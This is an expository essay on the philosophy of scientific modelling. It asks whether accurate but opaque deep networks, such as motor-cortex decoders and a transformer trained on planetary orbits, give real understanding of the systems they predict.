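# The interpretability paradox: what can be learned from a model more complex than the system it models

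## The objection and its background

The interpretability paradox is the problem that some scientific models predict well but nobody can understand them. Scientists increasingly model brains, behaviour and physical systems with deep networks, which are many-layered neural networks whose parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths) are learned from data. Such a network can predict very accurately what a nerve cell or a person will do and still be as hard to understand as the cell or the person, sometimes harder. The name is not a standard term, and critics more often complain that modellers have replaced one black box with another.

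### What a model is for

A model stands in for a target system, such as a retina, a solar system, or a person choosing between two gambles. In 1965, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed that an object A* is a model of A, for some observer, to the extent that the observer can use A* to answer questions about A. Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, thinks philosophers have wrongly neglected this definition. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, is a model of the sea in this sense, even though it looks nothing like the sea. It adds up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum closely follows the water level at a given place.

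Anyone who only wants to know when the tide will turn can stop there, but scientists usually also want what McClelland (2009), in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, describes as working out what an idea implies when unaided thought cannot. In his example, from the 1970s, psychologists believed that if two changes to a task each added their own separate delay to people's reaction times, the mind must work in discrete stages, each finishing before the next began. McClelland built a small model in which every stage continuously leaked information to the next. It generally produced separate, additive delays too, so such delays were not evidence for discrete stages. He got this result because he had kept the model crude, with information flowing only forwards and each unit taking a plain weighted sum of its inputs. People could learn from the model without believing that the mind really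 worked that way.

### How scientists train a deep network

To build a neural network that predicts how strongly a cell in the eye responds to a picture, researchers first choose an architecture, which specifies the number of units, the number of layers and the connections between units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of the incoming connections, adds up the products, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. The architecture therefore defines a family of possible functions, one for each setting of parameters such as the connection strengths, and training is a search through that family.

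The search starts from arbitrary parameters. The researchers feed in a picture x for which they have already measured the cell's response y, and they score the network's output f(x) with a loss function, for instance the squared error (f(x) − y)². If the cell fired 10 times and the output was 7, the loss is 9. They average the loss over all the training examples, calculate for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average, and shift each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

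new value = old value − η × (slope of the average loss with respect to that parameter)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and the researchers repeat it until the loss is low. Then they test the network on examples they had held back. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual practice in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. If the network does well, the researchers accept it, and if not, they change the set-up and train again. The only information about the retina in this procedure is a list of its measured responses, and no step refers to how the retina produces them.

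After training, the makers can see the exact value of every parameter and may still have no idea why one picture yields a 7 and another a 12. Such a model is opaque, meaning that its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The effect of any one connection depends on the strengths of many others, so a single parameter means little on its own. Units have no fixed role either, since swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but none of the outputs. Stein and Raidl add that the training process is also opaque, even to people with full access to it, because small differences in the starting values or the data can change its outcome. They suspect that some of this opacity is permanent, since a procedure without that sensitivity would be a different way of learning.

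### The objection, premise by premise

Stated exactly, the objection runs as follows.

1. To understand a target system by means of a model, a scientist needs a model simpler than the target system.
2. Deep networks that predict complicated systems well are not simpler than those systems.
3. Training selects for correct outputs and leaves the solution free, the solution being the particular internal procedure by which a system gets from input to output.
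4. So a deep network's good predictions give little understanding of its target system.

Two different objections lead to this conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 are about whether we can interpret the network, while premise 3 is about whether the network works the way the target does. People often conflate the two, but either can hold without the other. We could interpret a network and find that it works differently from the target, or be unable to interpret one that works the same way.

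Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was easy to read, and it was correct because hospitals had treated the asthmatic patients more aggressively. But it was backwards as an account of what asthma does to somebody with pneumonia. An exact physical duplicate of a cat's brain would have the opposite problem. It would have the right solution by construction, but a scientist who could not understand the original brain would not understand the duplicate either. The complaint that networks are unreadable is therefore separate from the complaint that they may not share their target's solution, and resolving one would not resolve the other.

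Premise 3 is hard to deny. Lipton notes that the usual training objective is only to minimise error, which a network might do "in a purely correlative fashion". McClelland, who has built network models for most of his career, goes further and argues that a model could fit all the available data perfectly and still not capture the process that produced them. The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting what a model does with what its target does. But McClelland's point holds for every model, including simple ones with three parameters. Deep networks differ from handwritten models in that they come with no proposed mechanism. A scientist who writes a model by hand proposes one, and a good fit then supports it a little.

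The objection also doesn't apply to someone who never offered the network as a model. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) distinguishes tools, which are means to an end, from models, which are concrete instances of a theory and of scientific interest in themselves. Researchers routinely use linear regression without supposing that the brain performs it. A deep network can also be used as a tool, in which case its opacity is at most an inconvenience.

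### Cats, firms and readers

Premise 1 is much older than deep networks. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener opened *The Role of Models in Science* (1945) with it. They wrote that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough to grasp without abstraction, which means replacing that part with a model of "similar but simpler structure". They concluded that science can understand the universe only through partial models, because the human mind is finite.

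They also joked that "the best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same cat", a material model being a physical stand-in such as a laboratory animal. *Advancing One Health Toxicology Through the Common Carp (Cyprinus carpio) Model*, a paper on carp as stand-ins for other animals, treats this as the central paradox of modelling, since a model that captured everything would keep all the complexity it was supposed to remove. McClelland makes the same point with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which rival mapmakers compete to add detail until their maps are life-size and no easier to use than the land itself.

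A second cat can still be a useful model if researchers can do experiments on it that they cannot do on the first. Biologists keep laboratory animals for this reason, and the philosopher Leo Apostel, whose 1960 paper Podnieks also revives, listed it among the main motives for modelling: the target may be too big, too small, too far away or too dangerous to experiment on. Deep networks are unusually easy to experiment on, since their makers can stop them, copy them, delete any unit and run them again. Under Premise 1, simplicity is the only advantage a model can have over its target, which leaves out ease of experiment.

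Computers turned the joke into a practical problem. Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, built a simulation of a business firm for the dissertation he published in 1963. It represented in detail how the firm decided what to produce and charge, and could run through many years of decisions in a short time. Bonini could vary the firm's procedures and surroundings, but he could not say why the firm behaved as it did: "we cannot pinpoint the explicit causal mechanism in the model." Starbuck (2004, *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*), a fellow student who had tried to simulate a firm himself and given up, named the difficulty Bonini's paradox. As a model grows more realistic, it becomes "just as difficult to understand as the real-world processes it represents".

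One dissertation is weak evidence for a general law, and a model can surely become more realistic in one respect without becoming harder to understand in every respect. But Bonini's simulation does resemble a deep network. Starbuck observes that a programmer can make a simulation record its own calculations, but that the record then contains so many tiny steps that analysing it becomes a research problem. Full access to the calculations therefore did not bring understanding in 1963, just as it does not with deep networks now. A trained network poses a further difficulty, because nobody chooses its rules as Bonini chose the rules in his program.

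The dispute took roughly its present form when psychologists began to train their own networks. Connectionists, whose movement revived in the 1980s, modelled reading, memory and speech with networks of simple units, usually dozens or hundreds of them. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that these networks might help psychologists develop theories of cognition, but were not themselves theories or simulations of theories.

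Green later made a similar case at length in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998). A computer model of grammar contains a rule for attaching nouns because, without it, nouns do not join noun phrases and the sentences come out wrong. But if someone asks why a network contains unit 123, the answer is probably "No reason in particular". If a network with 326 units reproduces some mental ability, nobody concludes that 326 of anything govern that ability, since 325 or 350 might have done as well. Green imagines a historian who trains a network on past uprisings to predict revolution or failure from economic conditions and public morale, with 72 uninterpreted units between input and output. The network works very well, but the historian has learned almost nothing about revolutions. Green suspected that networks owed much of their success to their sheer number of adjustable parts,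 and the only remedy he allowed was to interpret what goes on inside them. For networks that model the mind, he thought, that meant tying the units to real neurons and using only principles known to hold for neurons.

Mark Seidenberg had already replied to this line of attack in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). He argued that connectionism can supply a small set of general principles that apply across many domains, and that a theory built from those principles explains the data rather than only summarizing it. In *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, Goldsmith (1998) argues that theories come from scientists, not from models, and uses as an example the network that Seidenberg and McClelland trained in 1989 to pronounce written English words. The theory in that case consisted of two claims about readers, not a description of the network's units and connections. It held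 that readers have no mental dictionary with an entry for each word, and that a single process handles regular, irregular and invented words, where the standard account had two.

This seems right, and the later history of the reading network shows both the strengths and the limits of testing a theory this way. The network matched a wide range of findings about human readers. Then critics tested it on pronounceable non-words. People's answers on some sets of these follow fairly simple rules about 95% of the time, but the network's answers did so only about 60% of the time. Supporters of the two-process account concluded that no single process could handle both irregular words and non-words. In 1996 McClelland, Seidenberg and two colleagues published a very similar network with a better scheme for coding letters and sounds, and it read both about as well as people do. So the theory could be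 tested without anyone knowing what unit 123 was for. But the first network's failure didn't show whether the single process or the letter coding was at fault, and supporters of the two-process account drew the wrong conclusion. Even the second network's success proved only that one process is enough, and left open whether human readers use one, which is the issue in premise 3.

Goldsmith's best example is a study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients confuse words that look alike and also words that are related in meaning. An earlier network had shown both kinds of error after damage. Plaut and Shallice varied its architecture, its training and the way they scored it, and the errors persisted. In all the versions, familiar word meanings had become stable attractors, patterns of activity into which the network settles from anywhere nearby.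 This answers Green's point about unit 123, because the explanation lies in a property of the whole network that survives changes to its parts. It explains the errors in the networks, but applying the explanation to patients requires a further step.

### More complex in what sense?

Premises 1 and 2 both rest on a comparison between model and target, and the comparison comes out differently depending on what one counts.

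The obvious measure of complexity is the number of parameters, and by that measure premise 2 is often false. *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation* (2017) considers a piece of neural tissue with a million neurons and a thousand synapses on each, and arrives at a thousand features of the tissue for every parameter of the network that models it.

Counting parameters is a poor guide, however, as a formula with only one of them makes plain. Suppose an experiment yields four measurements: 0.27, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.55. Take the formula

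y(k) = the fractional part of 100^k × θ

for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, and set its single parameter θ to 0.27810455. The formula gives 0.278, 0.810, 0.046 and 0.55, each within a hundredth of the measurement. A longer θ will fit a longer list, and wider blocks of digits will fit it more closely, so one parameter can reproduce any finite set of numbers between 0 and 1. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, mention a one-parameter model that can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. Nobody learns anything about elephants from the parameter.

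The trick is that θ is just the data written out in a row. This suggests a better measure of complexity, the number of symbols in the shortest description that specifies the behaviour to the accuracy that matters. By this measure, the one-parameter formula is no simpler than the data, but a model with a vast number of parameters may be much simpler than its parameter count suggests. Dubova and colleagues show a polynomial of degree one thousand, with 1,001 coefficients, fitted to data from a cubic curve, which has four. Its prediction error is low, like that of a fitted cubic, so "roughly this cubic" describes it well enough for most purposes. However, no general method can find the shortest description. A researcher who fails to find a compact account of a network has not shown that none exists, which makes premise 2 hard to establish in this sense.

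A third matter is how much of a model a person can survey. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency requires that a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Many supposedly simple models fail this test. A linear formula with enough variables, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. What people can survey also depends on the level at which they describe the model. Dubova and colleagues cite a model of working memory by Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank that contains thousands of simulated neurons. Nobody could follow it neuron by neuron, but it makes sense as a handful of brain areas, each with its own way of learning. This is close to what scientists usually mean by intelligibility, which is how easily they can predict a model's qualitative behaviour without running the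 calculation.

All of these comparisons are between the network and the whole target system, but often the network should be compared with the regularity a researcher wants to find. Gregor Mendel could predict the proportions in which traits would appear in new generations from a few rules about genes he had never observed. Somebody could train a network with a million parameters to make the same predictions. It would be far simpler than the chemistry of a pea plant but far more complex than Mendel's rules, which are what a geneticist wanted. Similarly, a network much smaller than a brain can be far more complex than the regularity a neuroscientist is looking for. Premise 2 is most plausible as a claim about this second kind of comparison.

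### When simplicity helps

Scientists' preference for simple models is called parsimony, and Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A model can be parsimonious because it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms, or because it is inflexible and rules out most possible outcomes. The two often go together, but quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components and still makes extremely precise predictions. The one-parameter formula above has only one part, yet it rules out nothing.

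Inflexibility helps a model predict when its assumptions are sound. Most untested drugs do nothing, so a model that assumes no effect will usually do well. Dubova and colleagues see little evidence that complex models beat simple ones built on a few important variables in forecasting which offenders will reoffend or how fragile families will fare. In those cases, a deep network would be harder to understand and predict no better. When its assumptions are wrong, however, a simple model cannot capture the patterns they rule out. Statisticians used to add that flexible models predict poorly because they fit noise, but that is no longer a safe rule. As the number of parameters grows, error on new data can rise and then fall again, as it does with the thousand-degree polynomial. It is still unclear how well such models predict in entirely new settings, which matters to scientists who want to know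 what would happen under conditions nobody has measured.

Understanding how a model works is different from learning something about the world from it. A model with few parts tends to be easier to understand, but it can mislead people about the world. Dubova and colleagues describe an analysis of LEGO prices in which sets for older children come out as more expensive, cheaper or no different, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. The model without them is the easiest to read, but it may give readers the wrong idea of how age affects price.

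The requirement in premise 1 is therefore wrong. A scientist needs a description that is true of the target and short enough to hold in mind, but the model need not be that description. The scientist might instead find it by studying the model, as Plaut and Shallice found attractors in their networks. The objection still has considerable force, because nobody has yet found such a description for most networks, and a researcher with a deadline may have to choose between a model that predicts well and one that is understandable. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists who decode movement from brain activity already face that trade-off.

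## Motor cortex: accurate decoders that explain less

The motor cortex is a brain region that helps control voluntary movement. Researchers implant electrodes there to let paralysed people steer a cursor or a robotic arm. The signals go to a decoder, a program that estimates the intended movement from the cells' activity. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) compares decoders from several decades and concludes that they have become more accurate but contribute less to our understanding of the brain.

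### Adding up arrows

The earliest decoder she discusses grew out of experiments on monkeys. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to hold down a central button and then reach for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The eight lay 12.5 cm from the centre, in directions spread evenly through three-dimensional space. The researchers recorded from 282 cells and found none that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions. A typical cell fired fastest for reaches in one direction, its preferred direction, and more slowly the further the reach turned away from it. A simple formula fitted 224 of the cells:

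firing rate = b + k × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the reach and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's middle rate, and k is how far the rate rises above and falls below b. One cell had a b of about 17.4 impulses per second and a k of about 17.3. For that cell, the formula gives a rate of nearly 35 impulses per second for a reach in the preferred direction and hardly any for a reach in the opposite direction.

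A cell like this can't identify a direction by itself, since many different reaches produce the same firing rate. The population vector algorithm therefore combines the cells:

P = Σ (dᵢ − bᵢ) × Cᵢ

Cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the preferred direction of cell i, and dᵢ is that cell's current firing rate. A cell firing above its middle rate contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, and one firing below it contributes an arrow in the opposite direction. The sum, P, points in the estimated direction of movement.

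Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down on a flat screen, each with b = 20 and k = 10. The arm moves up and to the right, at 37° above the horizontal. This direction is 37° from the rightward cell's preferred direction and 53° from the upward cell's, and the cosines of these angles are about 0.8 and 0.6.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from b | Contribution (rightward, upward) |
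|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | +8 | (8, 0) |
| Up | 26 | +6 | (0, 6) |
| Left | 12 | −8 | (8, 0) |
| Down | 14 | −6 | (0, 6) |

The contributions add up to (16, 12), an arrow at 37°, which is the correct direction. With all 224 real cells, however, the population vector missed the true direction by 15.8° on average, and with 12 cells picked at random it missed by about 30°.

The algorithm assumes that every cell follows the cosine formula and that preferred directions are evenly spread, and both assumptions are false. Even in the 1986 data, the firing of 17 cells varied with direction but did not fit the formula. Uneven spread skews the result. If a fifth cell that prefers right is added to the example, the sum becomes (24, 12), which points at 27°, ten degrees off. Yet researchers decoded motor cortex this way for nearly three decades. Chirimuuta cites a finding that real-time use compensates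 for the error from uneven spread, presumably because a user who sees the cursor veer to one side can aim a little to the other.

### Replacing the sum with a network

In 2006, Wu and colleagues applied the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the movement and corrects it as new signals arrive. It smooths out noise that makes the cursor jitter, but it still assumes a linear relation between neural activity and movement. In 2012, David Sussillo and colleagues at Stanford dropped that assumption too. They trained a recurrent network, which has feedback loops that let its earlier activity influence its later output, to turn recordings directly into movements, without giving it a hypothesis about what the cells represent. Users reached their targets sooner with the network than with a Kalman filter.

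In *Making brain–machine interfaces robust to future neural variability*, Sussillo, Stavisky and colleagues (2016) measured how much a later network design improved decoding. In this design, the incoming neural signals alter the strengths of the feedback connections, so one network can hold many different mappings from activity to movement. They trained one copy on 154 days of recordings from one monkey and another on 250 days from a second monkey, randomly altering some of the firing rates so that the network would not rely too heavily on any one electrode. On held-out recordings, the network's output accounted for 81% and 84% of the variation in the two monkeys' hand velocity, compared with 57% and 52% for a Kalman filter refitted each day.

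This large gap shrank when the monkeys steered a cursor. They reached targets 7.3% and 10.8% faster with the network than with a Kalman filter calibrated that morning, and Sussillo and colleagues acknowledge that cursor control works well even under the false assumption of linearity. The network helped more when the signals deteriorated. With the most informative electrodes silenced, the monkeys hit 52% and 92% more targets per minute using the network. When the newest training data were months old, a filter trained on the last available day failed completely in ten of twelve sessions, while the network remained usable every day.

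The gain also depends on the task. In *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements*, the best network decoder let monkeys move virtual fingers at an average peak speed about 2.4 times as high as with a Kalman filter. That network had few layers, so even a modest departure from the linear filter can improve performance.

Much of what the 2016 network learned was how to cope with shifting electrodes, changing noise and lost signals, none of which is a fact about how motor cortex controls an arm. Someone who understood the network perfectly would therefore learn a good deal about the recording equipment. This is a difficulty for Chirimuuta, which she does not discuss. She thinks it reasonable to assume that a model predicts better because it more accurately represents the computation that the neurons perform.

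### The trade-off

Chirimuuta borrows a test of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A theory passes if scientists can foresee its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". Whether it passes depends on what those scientists know and can do, so training or new mathematics may make an unintelligible theory intelligible. De Regt and his co-author Dieks describe an oracle that predicts every observation correctly but gives no idea how, and they would not count it as a scientific theory.

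The population vector passes this test. If a cell that prefers downward movement fires strongly and one that prefers leftward movement fires moderately, anyone can see without doing the calculation that the arm will go down and slightly to the left. The builder of the recurrent decoder can't say even roughly how a change in firing will change the predicted movement. Chirimuuta traces the difference to four features of the older models: they come with a picture of how the cells might combine, they rest on explicit assumptions about what the cells encode, they are mostly linear, and their users know the function from input to output.

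She then argues that these features also make the older models inaccurate. The relation between brain activity and natural movement is complicated and non-linear, so a model that follows it closely must be too. Models of these neurons are therefore "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both". She finds the same pattern in networks fitted to visual neurons, and expects it wherever scientists want to predict a complex system outside simplified laboratory conditions. She does not claim that it holds throughout science.

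On Chirimuuta's account, neuroscientists lose the ability to ask a useful question as well as the feeling of comprehension. With a simple model, they can ask why the cells would compute this function and not another. The answer might be that it suits the neurons and muscles that receive the cells' output. They can't ask this about a function that remains implicit in a network's connection strengths. In response, some neuroscientists have proposed redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control the brain. Chirimuuta rightly rejects this, because it would settle the dispute by changing the meaning of the word.

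Better tools might eventually recover the function hidden in the network. Chirimuuta thinks this unlikely, but argues that the trade-off would remain even then, because the network would still be less intelligible than the population vector. The equations would be non-linear and have far more terms than the older models. They would not give a neuroscientist a comparable sense of how changing a variable would change the result, and they would be hard to turn into a circuit diagram.

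That is surely true, but it shows less than she concludes from it. The number of terms in an equation is a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to foresee. The thousand-degree polynomial, for example, behaved almost exactly like a cubic. More importantly, the argument compares models with each other, while her conclusion is that better prediction will not improve our understanding of the brain. Neuroscientists who build a network still have the population vector, so their understanding would fail to improve only if the network added nothing to what they already knew. The fact that the network is harder to interpret than the population vector doesn't show that it adds nothing.

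It is also unclear whether the recurrent decoder was ever a model of motor cortex. The population vector relies on the cosine formula, an encoding model that predicts a cell's response from a movement. The recurrent decoder maps activity directly to movement, with no explicit encoding model. Sussillo and colleagues offered it as a way to keep a prosthesis working. If it is a tool, the contrast is partly between an explanatory model and a device that nobody designed to explain anything. Networks that predict the responses of visual neurons fit her argument better.

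### Understanding through a false model

Chirimuuta argues that the population vector can provide more understanding than a more accurate network despite its false assumptions, because understanding doesn't have to rest on true or approximately true explanations. Philosophers call this position non-factivism. Like Rosenblueth and Wiener, she holds that people need models that leave things out, and she adds that such models must also distort some of what remains. A model with false assumptions can be "true enough" for a purpose, she says, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

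But a false model can also mislead, and the population vector may have done so. *The Black Box Paradox* (2025), a review of deep learning in research on motor control, recounts that neuroscientists first took directional tuning as evidence that motor cortex explicitly encodes the direction of movement. Later analyses showed that the same tuning could arise from dynamical processes that don't encode direction. If so, a neuroscientist could have understood the population vector perfectly and still been wrong about what the cells were doing. Using it to steer cursors successfully would not have revealed the mistake, because decoding only requires that direction can be recovered from the cells' activity.

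Researchers did learn from the algorithm that many broadly tuned cells jointly carry precise information about direction. This short statement is true whichever account of motor cortex turns out to be right. It seems simpler to say that a false model led researchers to a true description than that understanding doesn't require truth. Chirimuuta's trade-off could hold on either view.

### Understanding a model and understanding through it

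In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that complex models are harder to understand, but deny that this limits what people can learn from them. In their view, Chirimuuta confuses how easily scientists can understand a model with how much the model can help them understand a phenomenon. Neuroscientists' knowledge of the brain is spread across many models, experiments and diagrams, so no single model has to be easy to understand. A network that takes years to interpret might still be worth the effort.

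Crook and Kästner illustrate the point with two imaginary modellers of a behaviour determined by five factors. Bob's model adds two quantities, x₁ + x₂. He understands it completely, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model has a quantity for each of the five factors. She estimates 0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ in her head, makes mistakes, and always leaves out the fifth, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, even though she only partly understands her own model.

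This doesn't address the hard case. Alice's formula is a weighted sum, and she can see at a glance that raising x₂ matters more than raising x₄, so it passes de Regt's test easily. The example also stipulates that her quantities match the real factors. The user of a recurrent decoder has neither advantage. The example also treats prediction as enough for understanding, which is the point in dispute. Crook and Kästner say elsewhere that understanding also involves answering questions about a phenomenon and intervening on it, but the example doesn't test Alice on either. The argument therefore shows only that hard models could give understanding, and Crook and Kästner concede that whether scientists actually gain deeper understanding from complex models is an empirical question.

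They do describe some empirical evidence, from a study in which Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory over a delay. Some of the networks had connections whose strengths changed briefly with use, and others did not. Real synapses also change in this way, which may help the brain hold items in mind. Both sorts of network coped with distractions, but those with changeable connections held up better when they lost connections, and their activity looked more like that of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys. This real but modest gain came from comparing two designs that differed in a known respect, as Plaut and Shallice did with their damaged reading networks, and the researchers didn't need to decipher either design completely. But they began with a hypothesis and built it into some of the networks, whereas the recurrent decoder's designers had deliberately left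 hypotheses out.

Their other evidence comes from a network trained to recognise images. Cammarata and colleagues examined the part that detects curves, which has more than 50,000 parameters, and found that it carries out an algorithm they could describe in a few English sentences. They then rebuilt that part from scratch. This gives good reason to doubt that a function with very many terms must remain unintelligible. But Chirimuuta could reply that the few sentences are themselves a simple model, and that simple models lose accuracy. The trade-off fails only if the short description can predict most of what the network could. Crook and Kästner offer no such result for a decoder of motor cortex, so they haven't shown that the trade-off fails there.

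### When accuracy is enough

A person who controls a robotic arm through an implant wants it to go where they intend, and does not need a theory of motor cortex. Engineers can likewise choose a decoder by how well it works, without any opinion on what the cells encode. For example, *Balancing memorization and generalization in RNNs for high performance brain-machine Interfaces* (Costello, Temmar and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of network while monkeys controlled finger movements in real time, and a type of recurrent network did best.

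In *Lost in translation*, Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019) go further and argue that medicine may require models nobody can grasp. Giving clot-dissolving drugs to stroke patients at the roadside, before any scan, would improve average outcomes. It would also kill or further disable many of the 10% or so whose stroke is a bleed, so doctors wait for the scan. Treatment has to fit the individual, and individuals differ in many respects at once. Nachev and colleagues doubt that brains share the same detailed organisation, since the human genome holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits and a common estimate of the brain's complexity is about 10¹⁴. Feedback during development must supply the rest, and it can reach the same result in different ways. Even the 30 neurons that drive a lobster's gut produce the same rhythm with different settings in different animals.

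The genome calculation shows that brains can't be identical in every connection. They could still share common principles, because a short rule for learning can produce an enormous variety of wiring. It is quite possible that the rule a neuroscientist might want is simple, while the particular patient's brain that a doctor needs to understand is complicated.

Opacity is a problem even for a device, because the people responsible for it want to know when it will fail. Sussillo and colleagues tested their decoder by silencing electrodes and withholding months of data, which worked well but covered only the failures they had thought of. A decoder only reads signals from the brain, whereas some treatments change them. *The Black Box Paradox* accepts that accurate prediction is enough for some clinical uses, such as diagnosis from medical images, but not for treatments like personalised brain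 stimulation, which act on the causes of a movement problem. A network might predict movement very well from signals that merely accompany it, such as feedback from the moving arm, and stimulating the cells behind those signals might not help the patient.

Saying that accuracy is enough concedes the objection entirely, because the objection was only about understanding. It would then be a mistake to treat the device's success as evidence of understanding. The same review criticizes some readers for concluding that a decoder that turned motor cortex activity into text had revealed the brain's code for handwriting.

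### Networks as a source of hypotheses

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists can use opaque networks and still aim for understanding. If a network only suggests a hypothesis, and scientists then test the hypothesis by other means, their reasons for believing it don't depend on how the network works. His argument separates discovery, where an idea may come from anywhere, from justification, where it needs evidence. A neuroscientist could notice an odd pattern in a decoder, guess that motor cortex has the same pattern, and run an experiment on motor cortex to find out. Crook and Kästner's own proposal also ends with ordinary experiments on brains to test what researchers found in the network.

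Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why the separate test is necessary. Scientists check that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and they check that an explanation of the model is faithful by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check tests how the target system produces its outcomes, so even perfect results on both wouldn't settle that question. Oh and Jin add that a description of a network becomes a serious hypothesis about the world only once scientists have related it to existing theory or to evidence they could collect. Until then, scientists can't tell whether the description is a clue about the world or reflects a quirk of the training data.

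This concedes premise 3 of the objection, that training does not determine the solution, but the network can still suggest hypotheses even though it cannot prove them. Their value depends on whether they survive testing more often than the ones scientists would have come up with anyway, since otherwise the network only adds more experiments to run.

Opacity therefore matters more for some scientific aims than for others. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, illustrates this with cancer genomics. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops need to know which molecules act on which others, and they can't extract this from a large opaque model. They can still use the model to sort tumours into types, because they can check its groupings against clinical and laboratory measurements. But Ratti also warns that the tools influence which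 aims scientists pursue. A field that set out to find mechanisms may drift towards prediction and classification because its new tools are good at those. Ratti argues this from the nature of the tools and doesn't measure how far any field has moved. Crook and Kästner's reply doesn't resolve this worry, because a network that doesn't reduce anyone's understanding may still occupy people who would otherwise have been looking for an explanation.

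Neuroscientists still disagree about what motor cortex cells encode, if anything, so it is hard to tell whether a network has found the right explanation. Planetary motion allows a more direct test, because physicists already know the law that governs it.

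## Planetary orbits: prediction without the law

Newton's law of gravitation states that two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, at a distance r from each other, attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Newton's second law of motion adds that a body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass. A planet's own mass therefore cancels out, and its acceleration towards the sun depends only on the sun's mass and the distance.

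These two rules are enough to produce an orbit. The Earth is about 149.6 million km from the sun and moves at right angles to the sun's direction at about 30 km per second. In a week it travels 18 million km along that line, while the sun's pull draws it 1.1 million km inwards. By Pythagoras's theorem, it ends the week 149.6 million km from the sun, almost exactly as far away as it began. Anyone who repeats the calculation week after week will trace out a near-circle, and a somewhat different starting speed gives an ellipse. The two latest positions can stand in for position and velocity, since

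next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and nothing that happened earlier makes any difference.

The motion of a solar system follows from this short law and a list of masses, starting positions and velocities. A deep network that predicts the same motion is far more complex than that description, so premise 2 of the objection, that the network is no simpler than its target, is true here.

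### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They recorded each one as a sequence of 1,000 positions, a week or six months apart, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Transformers work on sequences of separate symbols, or tokens, so the researchers divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token.

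The model predicted orbits very well, even for solar systems outside its training data. Its mean squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics or some other way of continuing orbits, Vafa and colleagues tested how it learned new tasks. Every learning method has an inductive bias, the set of assumptions it uses to choose among answers that fit the data. A physicist with a few measurements from an unfamiliar solar system will assume that events there depend on masses, positions and velocities. If the network had learned mechanics, it should extrapolate in the same way.

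For their inductive bias probe, the researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The quantity to predict in each dataset was a simple, randomly chosen function of the orbit's Newtonian state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the network on each dataset, then collected its predictions for other orbits. If the network had a Newtonian bias, each copy should give nearly the same prediction for two orbits in nearly the same state, whichever function it had learned. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on simple models that received the state directly. The transformer did badly, with its copies often giving different predictions for orbits in very similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

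### The wrong law

Vafa and colleagues also tested for the force itself. They fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces acting on the planets of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and looked for the law behind its predictions with symbolic regression. This is a computer search through formulas, built from a fixed stock of operations, for a short one that reproduces a given set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas. Here is one of them beside Newton's, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

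Newton: F ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

Recovered: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

The recovered formula doesn't contain the distance, and neither do two of the other four. The same search, run on the predictions of a simple model that had received the true state, returned Newton's law for all five samples.

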